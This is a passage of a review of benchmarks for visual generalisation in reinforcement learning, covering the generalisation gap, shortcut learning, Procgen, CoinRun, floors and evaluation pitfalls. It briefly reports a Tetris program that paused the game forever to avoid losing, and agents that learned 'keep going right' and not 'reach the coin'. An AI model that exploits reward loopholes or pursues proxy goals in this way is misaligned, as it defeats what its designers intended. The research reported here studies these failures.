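# Benchmarks for visual generalisation in reinforcement learning agents

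## How visual generalisation in reinforcement learning is defined and measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Many agents choose their actions from images, such as the screen of a video game or a camera picture in a robot simulation. Visual generalisation is the ability of such an agent to keep performing its task when the scene looks different but the task stays the same. For example, a robot arm that has learned to open a door should still open it after someone repaints the wall. Trained agents often fail tests like this, and researchers have built benchmarks (standard tasks with a fixed scoring procedure) to find out when and why they fail.

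### From image to action

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state s, which in a simulator lists facts such as the positions and speeds of objects and the goal's location. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state according to transition probabilities P, which represent the environment's physics. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Researchers usually discount this sum by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

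An agent that learns from images receives an observation o, a picture that a rendering function produces from the underlying state, and never the state itself. The agent's policy, written π(a | o), gives the probability of each action a given the image. The policy is usually a neural network with two parts, an encoder that turns the image into a vector of features and a policy head that turns the features into an action. In one set of experiments in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), the encoder reduces a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels (12,288 numbers) to 256 features, which are the head's only input.

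Training adjusts the encoder and head together to increase the return. This objective doesn't specify which parts of the image are relevant to the task. If the colour of the sky happens to predict the rewarded action in every training image, sky colour is as useful to the network as the position of the obstacle the agent should avoid.

### The generalisation gap

To test for this, a benchmark needs several versions of one environment that differ only in appearance. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, write such a family in a form that simplifies to

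M(v) = (S, A, P, r, O(v)).

Every member has the same set of states S, the same actions A, the same physics P and the same reward r. Only the rendering function O(v) changes. The index v is the visual configuration: wall colour, lighting, the picture in the background. The expected return of a policy in one configuration is

J(π, v) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the agent chooses each action from an image that O(v) has rendered. Averaging J over the training configurations gives J(π, train), and averaging it over the test configurations gives J(π, test). The generalisation gap is the difference:

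Δ(π) = J(π, train) − J(π, test).

A gap of zero means that the policy gets the same return under the new appearance as under the old. Zelezetsky and colleagues take the absolute value of the difference and count a policy as visually general when it is below a small threshold. The signed difference is more informative because it distinguishes an agent that got worse from one that happened to face an easier test. Many benchmarks use the same formula with the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task, instead of the return.

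The test is zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no further training in the new conditions. A policy with memory may adapt within a single test episode, but it carries nothing over to the next. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a general framework that covers the visual case. It describes an environment as a collection of versions, each fixed by a context. The context may be a random seed used to generate a game level, or a list of settings for colours and camera angle, and it changes only between episodes. A benchmark consists of an environment, a set of training contexts, a set of test contexts and a budget of training steps.

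What a test measures depends on how the designer chooses the training and test sets. If both come from the same distribution, as when an agent trains on 200 random levels and is tested on new ones from the same generator, the test measures whether the agent has memorised its training levels. If the test contexts lie outside the training range, it measures extrapolation. An intermediate kind of test combines familiar values in new ways. For example, an agent that trained on red walls in bright light and blue walls in dim light may fail when it meets a blue wall in bright light. Kirk and colleagues object to benchmarks whose only control is a random seed, because researchers who cannot set wall colour and lighting separately cannot run such a test or tell which of the two caused a failure.

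### Four distances between training and test

The word "generalisation" covers changes of very different sizes. The smallest affect only how states look. For example, the floor may be green instead of grey while the obstacle stays in the same place. A larger change takes the agent to new levels of the same game, as in Procgen, a suite of games with machine-generated levels. The platforms and enemies are in different places, and the backdrop is often different too, so the agent faces new situations as well as new images. New scenes or bodies are a larger change still. An unfamiliar house has a different floor plan, and a different robot arm responds differently to the same command. The largest change is to a new task, where the reward is different and the agent needs some indication of the new goal.

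Only the first of these changes is purely visual. With the other three, a score may fall for visual reasons, but it may equally fall because the layout is harder, the physics are different or the goal is one the agent never learned to pursue. Most benchmarks don't isolate the visual part. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the states and 29 varied the rendering, but only 10 varied the rendering alone.

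Changing only the rendering function can still alter the problem. In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) propose that a single policy should be optimal in every training and test environment of a benchmark, and that the agent should receive all the information it needs to find the best action. They give the example of a benchmark that varies gravity but shows the agent only its current joint positions and speeds. The agent cannot tell low gravity from high, although the best action differs between the two. Among visual changes, a new wall texture leaves the best action unchanged. But turning the camera until the goal is out of view, or dimming the light until a ledge is invisible, removes information the task requires, so even a flawless policy loses return. Camera and lighting changes therefore need closer checking than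 colour and background changes, which usually satisfy the principle.

### Shortcuts and observational overfitting

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the general phenomenon its common name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change in a way that the intended rule would still work. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could therefore separate the two, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location. The network learned to use location. It scored very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the shapes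 were moved. The first test could not have exposed the problem, however many pictures it contained, because all three rules give the same answers on it.

Geirhos and colleagues also cite a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. The program exploited a loophole in the reward, and would do so whatever the game's colour scheme. Visual benchmarks instead test for policies that pursue the intended reward but rely on the wrong part of the image.

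Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied exactly this case. They say that an agent overfits observationally when it comes to rely on properties of the image that have no bearing on the underlying dynamics. Their model splits the image in two:

image = h( f(s), g(s; θ) ).

The function f renders what matters in every level, such as the player's character, the monsters and the items. The function g renders the rest, the background and textures, in a way that depends on the level θ. The function h combines the two. Because g also takes the state s as an input, the irrelevant part of the picture changes with the state of the game and therefore carries information about it, but the relationship between the two differs from level to level.

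Song and colleagues showed the problem in practice with the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. They trained an agent on 47 levels, rewarding it for moving to the right, until it reached a reward of 5,000, then tested it on 11 levels it had not seen. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. The game is deterministic, so the same moves always produce the same clock readings, and an agent can use the clock to tell where it is in a memorised run. Two further experiments supported this explanation. When the researchers showed an agent only the scoreboard, it still trained to a reward of 5,000. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation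 of 40 between training runs.

The scoreboard was thus enough for agents to succeed in training, but its presence hurt performance on new levels by a modest amount, about 8 and 11 per cent. Other cues remained on the screen, as the maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backwards as Sonic runs forwards. The new levels also had new layouts, so we cannot tell from the Sonic scores alone how much of the remaining difficulty was visual.

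For that reason Song and colleagues went on to artificial problems with fixed dynamics. The simplest is the linear-quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem in which a good action is a fixed linear function of the state. They gave the agent 100 numbers that encode the state in the same way in every level, and 1,000 more that encode it in a way peculiar to each level. In a single training level either block is enough to recover the state, so the agent can mix them freely:

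action = α × (answer from the shared block) + (1 − α) × (answer from the level's own block).

Every value of α gives a perfect training score, but only α = 1 works in a new level, where the second block follows a different code. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, does not remove the level-specific component, so a generalisation gap must arise. In their experiments on the full problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the size of the irrelevant block. This can happen even if the network has no bias towards the background, as long as using the background does not lower the training score.

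### A worked example with three policies

In a small game invented to illustrate the logic, each episode has ten rounds. In each round a coin appears on the left or the right with equal probability, the agent steps left or right, and it earns 1 point if it steps towards the coin. During training the background is blue whenever the coin is on the left and orange whenever it is on the right.

The table gives the average scores of three policies in training and under three visual shifts. The first policy steps towards the coin. The second ignores the coin and steps left when the background is blue and right when it is orange. The third ignores the image and always steps left. In the first shift, the background colour is random in each round. In the second, the two colours are swapped. In the third, both colours are slightly darker but still recognisably blue and orange.

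| Policy | Training | Random colours | Swapped colours | Darker colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the coin | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Follows the background | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Always steps left | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The coin policy and the background policy have equal training scores, and no amount of further testing under the training colours would tell them apart. Under random colours, the gap is 0 for the coin policy and 5 for the background policy. Under swapped colours, the background policy's gap doubles to 10, so the size of a gap depends on both the policy and the shift. Darker colours give both policies a gap of 0, so a researcher who tested only that shift would have wrongly concluded that the background policy was robust.

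The policy that always steps left has a gap of 0 in every column because its actions don't depend on appearance, but it has learned nothing about the task.

### Why a score needs a floor

Kirk and colleagues give the same warning in general terms, noting that a policy that acts at random will probably show no gap. They recommend judging agents first by their test score and using the gap as a supplement. The gap can also shrink because an agent does worse in training. If a new training method lowers the training score from 90 to 65 and leaves the test score at 60, the gap falls from 30 to 5, but the agent performs no better in the new conditions. Kirk and colleagues still consider the gap useful where a predictable score matters more than a high one, since a user may prefer a weaker agent whose training performance reliably predicts its later performance.

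A test score needs to be compared with a floor, which is the score of a policy that acts at random or ignores the image. In the coin game the floor is 5. The background policy also scores 5 under random colours, so it has kept none of its performance above the floor, even though 5 is half its original score.

Agents can score surprisingly high on a navigation task without vision. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents had no camera and received only the coordinates of the goal and a running measure of their own position and heading. In houses they had never visited, they reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes, largely by following walls and remembering where they had been. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger collection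 of houses, reached it in 94.0 per cent. A success rate in the nineties on this task is therefore no evidence that an agent uses its camera. The benefit of sight appears in a measure that also counts how direct the route was, on which the sighted agent scored 83.0 and the blind one 62.9.

A baseline without vision is most informative when it is the best policy anyone can obtain without the image. When Wijmans and colleagues removed the blind agent's memory, its success rate on the same task fell by some 95 points, to nearly zero. Reporting only this weaker baseline would attribute to vision success that an agent can achieve with memory instead.

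Earlier benchmarks had the same problem. In embodied question answering, an agent explores a simulated house to answer a question about it. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) reports that models given only the text of the question matched or beat the best methods of the time, except when the agent started extremely close to the object. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes agents that reached leading scores on Atari games by memorising a good sequence of button presses, regardless of what was on the screen. This worked because the games were deterministic. The paper proposes making the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen, which disrupts memorised sequences but still allows an agent that watches the screen to recover.

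How well a trivial policy scores also depends on the measure. In KAGE-Bench's platform game, a fixed policy that holds down "right" and "jump" completes the course in 59 per cent of episodes. Its return is about −5,000, far worse than trained agents achieve, because each jump incurs a penalty. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore consider success rate and return together.

### What a gap can show

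A drop in an agent's score after a purely visual shift is strong evidence that the agent depends on a nuisance factor, a visible feature that the best policy could ignore. This holds if the shift hides nothing the task requires, the agent scored well above the floor in training, and the drop is larger than the variation between training runs. Because the physics and rewards are unchanged, the drop can only come from how the policy responds to the new images, as Cherepanov and colleagues prove.

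Showing that an agent fails after a visual change is a weaker finding than showing that it learned a shortcut. Suppose an agent trains in front of a black wall in every episode, then fails in front of a purple one. The agent cannot have used the black wall as a cue, because the wall was there whichever action was right. More probably, the purple wall produces features unlike any the policy head received in training, and the head responds badly to them. To demonstrate a shortcut, an experimenter has to show that some feature predicted the right action during training and that performance suffers when that link is broken. The random colours in the coin game do this, and the black rectangle over Sonic's scoreboard does it differently. Many visual benchmarks change a background that was constant or unrelated to the task in training, so the failures they find are real but may reflect poor tolerance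 of visual change rather than reliance on a false cue.

Finding no gap supports a weaker conclusion than finding one. It shows that the agent is robust to the shifts tested, at the strengths tested, and the darker colours of the coin game show how narrow that robustness can be. Confidence grows with the variety of the shifts, especially if they include shifts designed to break a particular suspected cue.

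Neither result shows whether the encoder or the policy head is at fault, because a score tests the two together. When the wall turns purple, the encoder's features may no longer contain the obstacle's position, in which case no head could act correctly on them. Or the features may still contain the position but be shifted into a range that this particular head handles wrongly. Zelezetsky and colleagues draw the same distinction between a limit of the representation and a head forced to extrapolate. The first needs a better encoder, while the second may need only a head trained on more varied features. A high test score is ambiguous in the same way. The encoder may have discarded the background, or it may pass the background on in full to a head that has learned to ignore it. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to examine the features or hold one of the two parts fixed while changing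 the other.

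## Procgen: testing agents on unseen game levels

The *Sonic* experiments had only a few dozen levels, and agents trained on so few generalised too poorly for researchers to measure progress. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game that avoids this shortage by generating its own levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to Procgen, a suite of 16 games. Both teams worked at OpenAI. Procgen became a standard test of whether an agent trained on some levels can play others.

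### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with saws, pits and pacing enemies in between. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and the only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A program generates each level from a numeric seed. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are more than four billion seeds. The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character. In the original version, two small squares in the corner of the image also showed the character's speed, which a single still image would not otherwise reveal.

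Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. They compared Nature-CNN, a small encoder from early Atari research, with IMPALA, a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent reached the coin.

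| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks played those levels almost perfectly and failed a third of the new ones. The gap between IMPALA's scores on training and new levels shrank to about two points at 4,000 training levels because its score on new levels rose. Nature-CNN's gap also eventually fell below two points, but about a third of that reduction came from a ten-point drop in its training score.

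In Procgen's later version of CoinRun, which is harder and lacks the speed squares, a policy trained on blanked-out images still reaches the coin about half the time. An agent that succeeds in 67 per cent of new levels has therefore gained less from visual input than that figure suggests.

Several methods narrowed the generalisation gap when agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels: penalising large network weights, randomly switching off units, normalising each layer's outputs, and covering random rectangles of the image with random colours. Combining three of them was only slightly better than using one, so they may all address the same problem. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of these. This does not change how the game looks, which suggests that part of the gap came from agents memorising sequences of moves rather than from the levels' appearance.

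The coin is at the right-hand end of every CoinRun level, so "go to the coin" and the shortcut "keep going right" earn the same score on both new and old levels. Testing on new levels therefore can't reveal which rule an agent has learned. Researchers could only tell the two apart later, by moving the coin.

### Sixteen games with one protocol

Procgen includes CoinRun and 15 other games, many of them modelled on arcade classics. In Miner, a robot digs through dirt to collect diamonds and then reach an exit, while avoiding falling boulders. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. In Heist, the player needs keys to open matching coloured locks in a maze and reach a gem. StarPilot is a shooting game, and in BigFish the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. All 16 games give the agent a 64-by-64 colour image and the same 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games.

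Procgen has two difficulty settings. On easy, researchers train an agent on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps, which took about 3 GPU-hours per game in 2020. On hard, they use 500 levels and 200 million steps, which took about 24 GPU-hours. They then test the agent, without further training, on levels drawn from all those the generator can produce. The training levels are such a small share of these that almost every test level is new to the agent.

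Raw scores differ widely between games, so Cobbe and colleagues convert each average return R to a common scale before averaging over games:

normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

R_max is the highest return achievable in practice. R_min is the return of a policy trained on masked images, so a score of 0 means that the agent does no better than a blind one. CoinRun gives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, and its constants are R_min = 5 and R_max = 10. An agent that reaches the coin in 80 per cent of levels has an average return of 8 and a normalised return of (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6. An agent that acts at random can score below 0, because a blind policy can still learn that running right and jumping earns reward.

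### How many levels an agent needs

In the main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game at the hard setting. Agents overfitted small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents on increasingly large sets of generated *Super Mario Bros.* levels and tested them on 1,000 others. They also found that agents trained on more levels generally played better on unseen ones.

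In many games, training scores also rose once the training set passed a certain size. This was less expected, because in ordinary image classification a larger training set is usually harder to fit. The earlier CoinRun paper reports scores for a variant with coins scattered over many platforms. With 100 training levels, agents averaged 14.0 in training and 2.2 on new levels. With 1,600 levels, the training score fell to 10.4 while the test score rose to 8.9, and with 409,600 levels both were about 15.2.

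Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Generated levels vary in difficulty, and skills learned on the easy ones help the agent get started on the hard ones. Their single-level experiments fit this explanation. In each of eight games, they trained an agent on only one difficult level, and after 200 million steps its average return was zero because it never came across a reward to learn from.

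Another experiment followed the long-standing practice in Atari training of starting every run in the same place. Agents always began on the same first level, advanced to a fixed second level if they succeeded, and returned to the first when they failed. They rarely got past the twentieth level in any game. In most games they became competent at the early levels, and their training curves looked like steady progress. When the researchers put the levels in random order, scores fell drastically, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

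Cobbe and colleagues also tested the effect of network size by comparing Nature-CNN with IMPALA networks of normal, double and quadruple width. Wider networks learned faster from unlimited levels and scored higher on new levels after training on 500. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train. Because the larger networks were better at the games overall, their higher test scores are weak evidence that they handle changes in appearance better.

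### Layout and appearance change together

Cobbe and colleagues describe visual generalisation as "a primary source of difficulty" in all 16 games. The standard scores can't confirm this, because the seed determines a level's layout and the position and timing of its objects as well as its background and choice of sprites (the small pictures that represent characters and objects). A new level of Maze, for example, has new corridors and usually new wall textures too.

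An agent may fail in an unseen maze because its encoder responds badly to the unfamiliar texture, or because it never learned to navigate mazes. Or it may have recognised each of its 200 training mazes by texture and replayed a memorised route, which would be a true shortcut. All three produce a high training score and a low test score.

The standard protocol reports only an agent's scores on training levels and new levels, which isn't enough to separate the effect of new layouts from that of new appearance. That would take an additional test, with the training layouts redrawn in unfamiliar textures. Suppose an agent scores 9 on its training levels and 4 on new ones. If it scored 8 on the redrawn levels, most of the drop would come from the layouts. If it scored 4, the change in appearance would be enough to explain the drop.

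The redrawing would also need care, because colour is part of the task in some of the games. An agent that ignored colour would be robust to recolouring but unable to play these games. In Heist, a key opens the lock of the same colour. In Plunder, a sea battle, a picture in the corner of the screen shows the colour of the ships to attack.

*C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) addresses a complaint similar to that of Kirk and colleagues, that researchers who control only the seed cannot choose what a level contains. Procgen's easy and hard settings are also so coarse that some easy levels are harder than some hard ones. *C-Procgen* exposes more than 200 parameters across the 16 games, so researchers can set the number of sections in a platform level, the size of a maze, the character's speed or the reward for finishing. They can also give each parallel copy of a game its own settings and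 change them between episodes. Game steps take about 10 per cent longer than in the original.

This lets researchers check whether agents fail because test levels are longer or more complicated than training levels. C-Procgen is less useful for studying visual generalisation, because the parameters that Tan and colleagues describe mostly concern rules, rewards, abilities and maps, not textures and backgrounds. One parameter, the size of the visible area, changes the image, but reducing it also removes information the player may need. C-Procgen also has no standard set of training and test conditions, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, so results from different studies that use it may not be comparable.

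### The 2020 competition

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, that compared many methods on the same test. The competition drew 545 registrants, and the organisers evaluated 4,805 submissions. Teams submitted training code instead of trained agents, and the organisers ran it on the 16 public games and on four that no participant had seen. Each agent had 8 million steps and two hours on one graphics processor.

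The ten finalists' code trained agents under two conditions, with unlimited levels and with 200 levels per game. Agents in both conditions were tested on 1,000 random levels per game, so the difference between the two scores measures how much performance drops when agents train on only 200 levels. This avoids a weakness of the usual generalisation gap, which compares performance on two different sets of levels.

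| Entry | Unlimited training levels | 200 training levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI (winner of both tracks) | 0.768 | 0.608 | 0.160 |
| MSRL | 0.670 | 0.529 | 0.141 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.734 | 0.445 | 0.290 |
| Organisers' PPO baseline | 0.370 | 0.200 | 0.169 |

The winning team more than doubled the baseline's score with both unlimited levels and 200 levels, but its score fell about as much as the baseline's when training was limited to 200. Most of its advantage therefore came from faster learning in general. Schapke came second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200.

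The finalists disagreed about whether altering training images helps. TRI found that randomly shifting the images worked most consistently. MSRL saw no benefit from altering images and came second in the 200-level track with plain PPO, a penalty on large weights and careful tuning. Almost every finalist gained a lot from extensive hyperparameter tuning, so part of a later method's lead over an untuned baseline may come from tuning.

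One finalist, team Gamma, also found that its trained agent sometimes got stuck when it always took its most probable action, because a wrong move that changed nothing led to the same image and so to the same wrong move. When the agent instead chose at random according to the policy's probabilities, it died too often in unfamiliar levels. The team compromised by reducing the randomness, which raised its score in every game.

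### What the gap measures

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, showed that this choice can decide whether an agent appears to have learned anything. He argues that researchers should compare every gap with a random floor measured on the same levels and state how the agent chose its actions.

Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels of eight games for 8 million steps, with two encoders and three training runs for each. He tested each trained agent on the same 100 new levels with two methods of choosing actions. Sampling draws each action according to the policy's probabilities, while the greedy rule always takes the most probable action. The table compares his average scores with random play and with R_min, the original Procgen paper's score for a policy trained without the image.

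| Game | Random play | Trained without image | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 2.5 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | −1.5 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 1 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 1.5 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.5 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 3.5 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

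In Miner, the same network scores five times as much as random play when its actions are sampled, but only about half as much as random play when it follows the greedy rule. In FruitBot, the greedy rule does better, so no correction factor can convert results from one rule to the other.

Keshari considers two explanations for greedy scores below chance. One is the trap that team Gamma described, in which the agent repeats a useless move that a random player would soon abandon. The other is vote-splitting among equivalent actions. In Miner, three of the 15 actions all move the robot left. If each has a probability of 0.2 and another action has 0.25, the greedy rule picks that other action, even though the total probability of moving left is 0.6. Keshari tested the second explanation by summing the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. Scores did not improve, and the average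 in Miner was 0.47. This result favours the first explanation but does not prove it, because he identified equivalent actions for each game as a whole, and some are equivalent only in certain situations.

Equivalent actions also distort a common check on whether training has finished. The entropy of a policy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. With 15 actions its maximum is ln 15, about 2.71, and a high value after training suggests that the policy is still undecided. Under Keshari's thresholds, six of the eight games would trigger a warning, but between 32 and 66 per cent of the measured entropy came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects. In Miner, entropy fell from 2.08 to 0.72 once he merged these actions, so the policy had mostly settled on what to do. In four of the six games with a warning, sampling actions from the policy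 gave clearly better results than random play.

The gap between training and test scores doesn't show whether any skill carried over to new levels, and Heist is the clearest example. Keshari trained agents on 200 Heist levels for 25 million steps, the standard length. They averaged 6.94 on those levels and 3.00 on new ones, a gap of 3.94. Random play scored 3.54 and 3.15 on the same two sets, so the agents had learned a good deal about their training levels, but none of it measurably helped them on new ones.

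A smaller gap between training and test scores therefore does not necessarily show better generalisation. In the same Heist experiment, one encoder's gap was 1.06 points smaller than the other's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0006). But both encoders scored close to random play on new levels, and about a third of the difference came from the training scores. The p-value for the encoders' difference on new levels also varied from 0.028 to 0.27 across Keshari's three random draws of test levels, so a researcher using only one draw could have reported either a significant difference or none.

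Keshari also examined the published code of 12 Procgen projects. The eleven that tested agents on new levels all used sampling for agents of this type, nine of them without explicitly choosing it at the point of evaluation. Six reported a running average collected while the agent was still learning, which mixes several versions of the policy. He does not claim that any published number is wrong, since each project treated training and test levels alike and sampling does measure the policy that was trained. However, published gaps rarely come with a measured floor.

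The agents in this study were weak, with a mean normalised score of 0.19 on new levels at 8 million steps. The competition's PPO baseline scored about the same (0.20) after as many steps, though on a different set of games. Stronger agents usually have more decisive policies, for which the two rules should nearly agree, as they do in StarPilot. Weak training is less likely to explain the Heist result, because the original Procgen curve for the easy version of the game also ends near the random floor.

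Random play is also a lenient standard. Keshari's Dodgeball agents score 1.09, significantly better than random, but a policy can reach 1.5 without seeing the screen. Compared with that blind policy, the agents show little or no benefit from seeing the screen in CoinRun and Dodgeball, as in Heist.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Agents remain far from the maximum score on the standard easy test. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean normalised score of 0.40 on new levels for its method, against 0.33 for the original PPO agents. The method learns to estimate the value of each action, with changes that make the estimate more stable. It gained most in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, where rewards are frequent. Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult.

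*Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) reports results equivalent to a mean score of roughly 0.64, higher than 0.40. Jesson and Jiang gave the network several consecutive frames, let its filters span time as well as space, and widened its layers. These changes reduced the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from a perfect score of 1, from 0.58 to 0.36. The competition winner had reached 0.61 in 2020 with a third of the standard training steps, although on 20 games and as the best of three attempts. Jesson and Jiang's baseline of about 0.42 was also well above the 0.33 that Chen and colleagues used, so these figures don't form a ranking or show a steady trend.

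Other recent results are even harder to compare. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raised test returns by 52 per cent over earlier agents that represent features in a curved space suited to tree-like structures, but they were comparing agents within one family of methods. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports Procgen returns under the greedy rule from the 200 levels on which its agents trained, so these returns measure learning speed, not performance on new levels. Zelezetsky and colleagues also used Procgen to test their perturbations of the encoder's features.

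*Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several robot-control models on Procgen without training them on the games. All had serious limitations, and results depended heavily on how the researchers presented the actions and worded the instructions. Much stronger general-purpose models have appeared since.

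*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) renders all 16 Procgen games at sizes from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels and finds that agents generalise better at higher resolutions. Some failures on new levels may therefore come from detail lost in the standard 64-by-64 image, rather than from reliance on misleading cues.

Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, focus instead on the behaviour agents learn. They call Maze and Heist the hardest Procgen games for generalisation, and note that for years methods barely outperformed a random walk on them. They trained networks to imitate people playing 200 levels of each game. Some players saw the whole maze and tended to take the shortest route, while others saw only the area around their character and had to explore. Both networks received the full image in training and testing, and came close to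 a perfect score on the training levels. On new levels, the network that imitated the explorers kept improving with training, while the other got slightly worse.

This experiment used imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, but the two networks had the same design and saw the same textures and layouts, so rendering differences cannot explain the result. Searching is a habit that works in any maze, unlike a shortest route, which is specific to one. At least some of the shortfall in these two games therefore comes from the behaviour an agent learns, and a better encoder alone might not remove it.

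## CoinRun: what trained agents responded to on the screen

A score on new levels measures how often an agent succeeds, but not which parts of the screen it relies on. Two research teams investigated this with CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs right, past saws and enemies, to reach a coin. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues searched a trained network for features that respond to particular objects, and found one for coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin and found that trained agents generally ran past it.

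### Finding objects in the encoder

Hilton and colleagues trained a network with PPO for about 2 billion time steps. The network had no memory and took one image at a time as input. It output a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic), which estimates future reward. Because CoinRun gives a reward only for the coin, the value is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, with a small discount for delay.

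The researchers wanted to know which objects on the screen raised or lowered this value. They studied the third of five convolutional layers, whose output is a stack of coarse grids called channels. Each channel responds to some visual pattern, and a high number at one position means that the pattern is present in that part of the image. If A(x) is the layer's output for an image x, and F is the rest of the network, the value is F(A(x)). A method called integrated gradients divides this value among the entries of A(x):

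attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα.

The integral averages how sensitive the value is to each entry as the layer's output is scaled from zero to its actual level. Each entry is then multiplied (⊙) by its average sensitivity. The products add up to F(A(x)) − F(0), the difference between the value of this image and the value when every entry is zero. The same calculation on the policy's output shows which objects made an action more or less likely.

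The researchers reduced the many channels to a few features by computing attributions for a few thousand images and applying non-negative matrix factorisation, which summarises a large table of numbers as combinations of a few patterns. They named each feature by looking at the game images that activated it most strongly. One responded to coins, another to saws and another to enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the value, and saws and enemies usually lowered it.

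The features also revealed some misperceptions. In one frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background lay next to a wall. The network treated it as a coin, and the value jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single time step. In another, the agent was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. The network mistook it for a saw, and the value fell from 94 to 85 per cent. Both errors were too brief to change what the agent did.

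Hilton and colleagues noted that the attributions are hard to interpret because every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with similar effect. Attributions from ordinary levels therefore can't show what the network would do with a coin that has no wall beside it.

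### Making the network blind to hazards

To check that the features mattered to the agent's behaviour, the researchers removed two of them, one for saws and one for enemies moving left. A feature corresponds to a direction v in the space of channels. Multiplying the next layer's weights by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

deletes whatever part of the signal lies along v and leaves the rest alone. The researchers did no retraining. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with whenever it failed. The table gives failures as a percentage of all levels.

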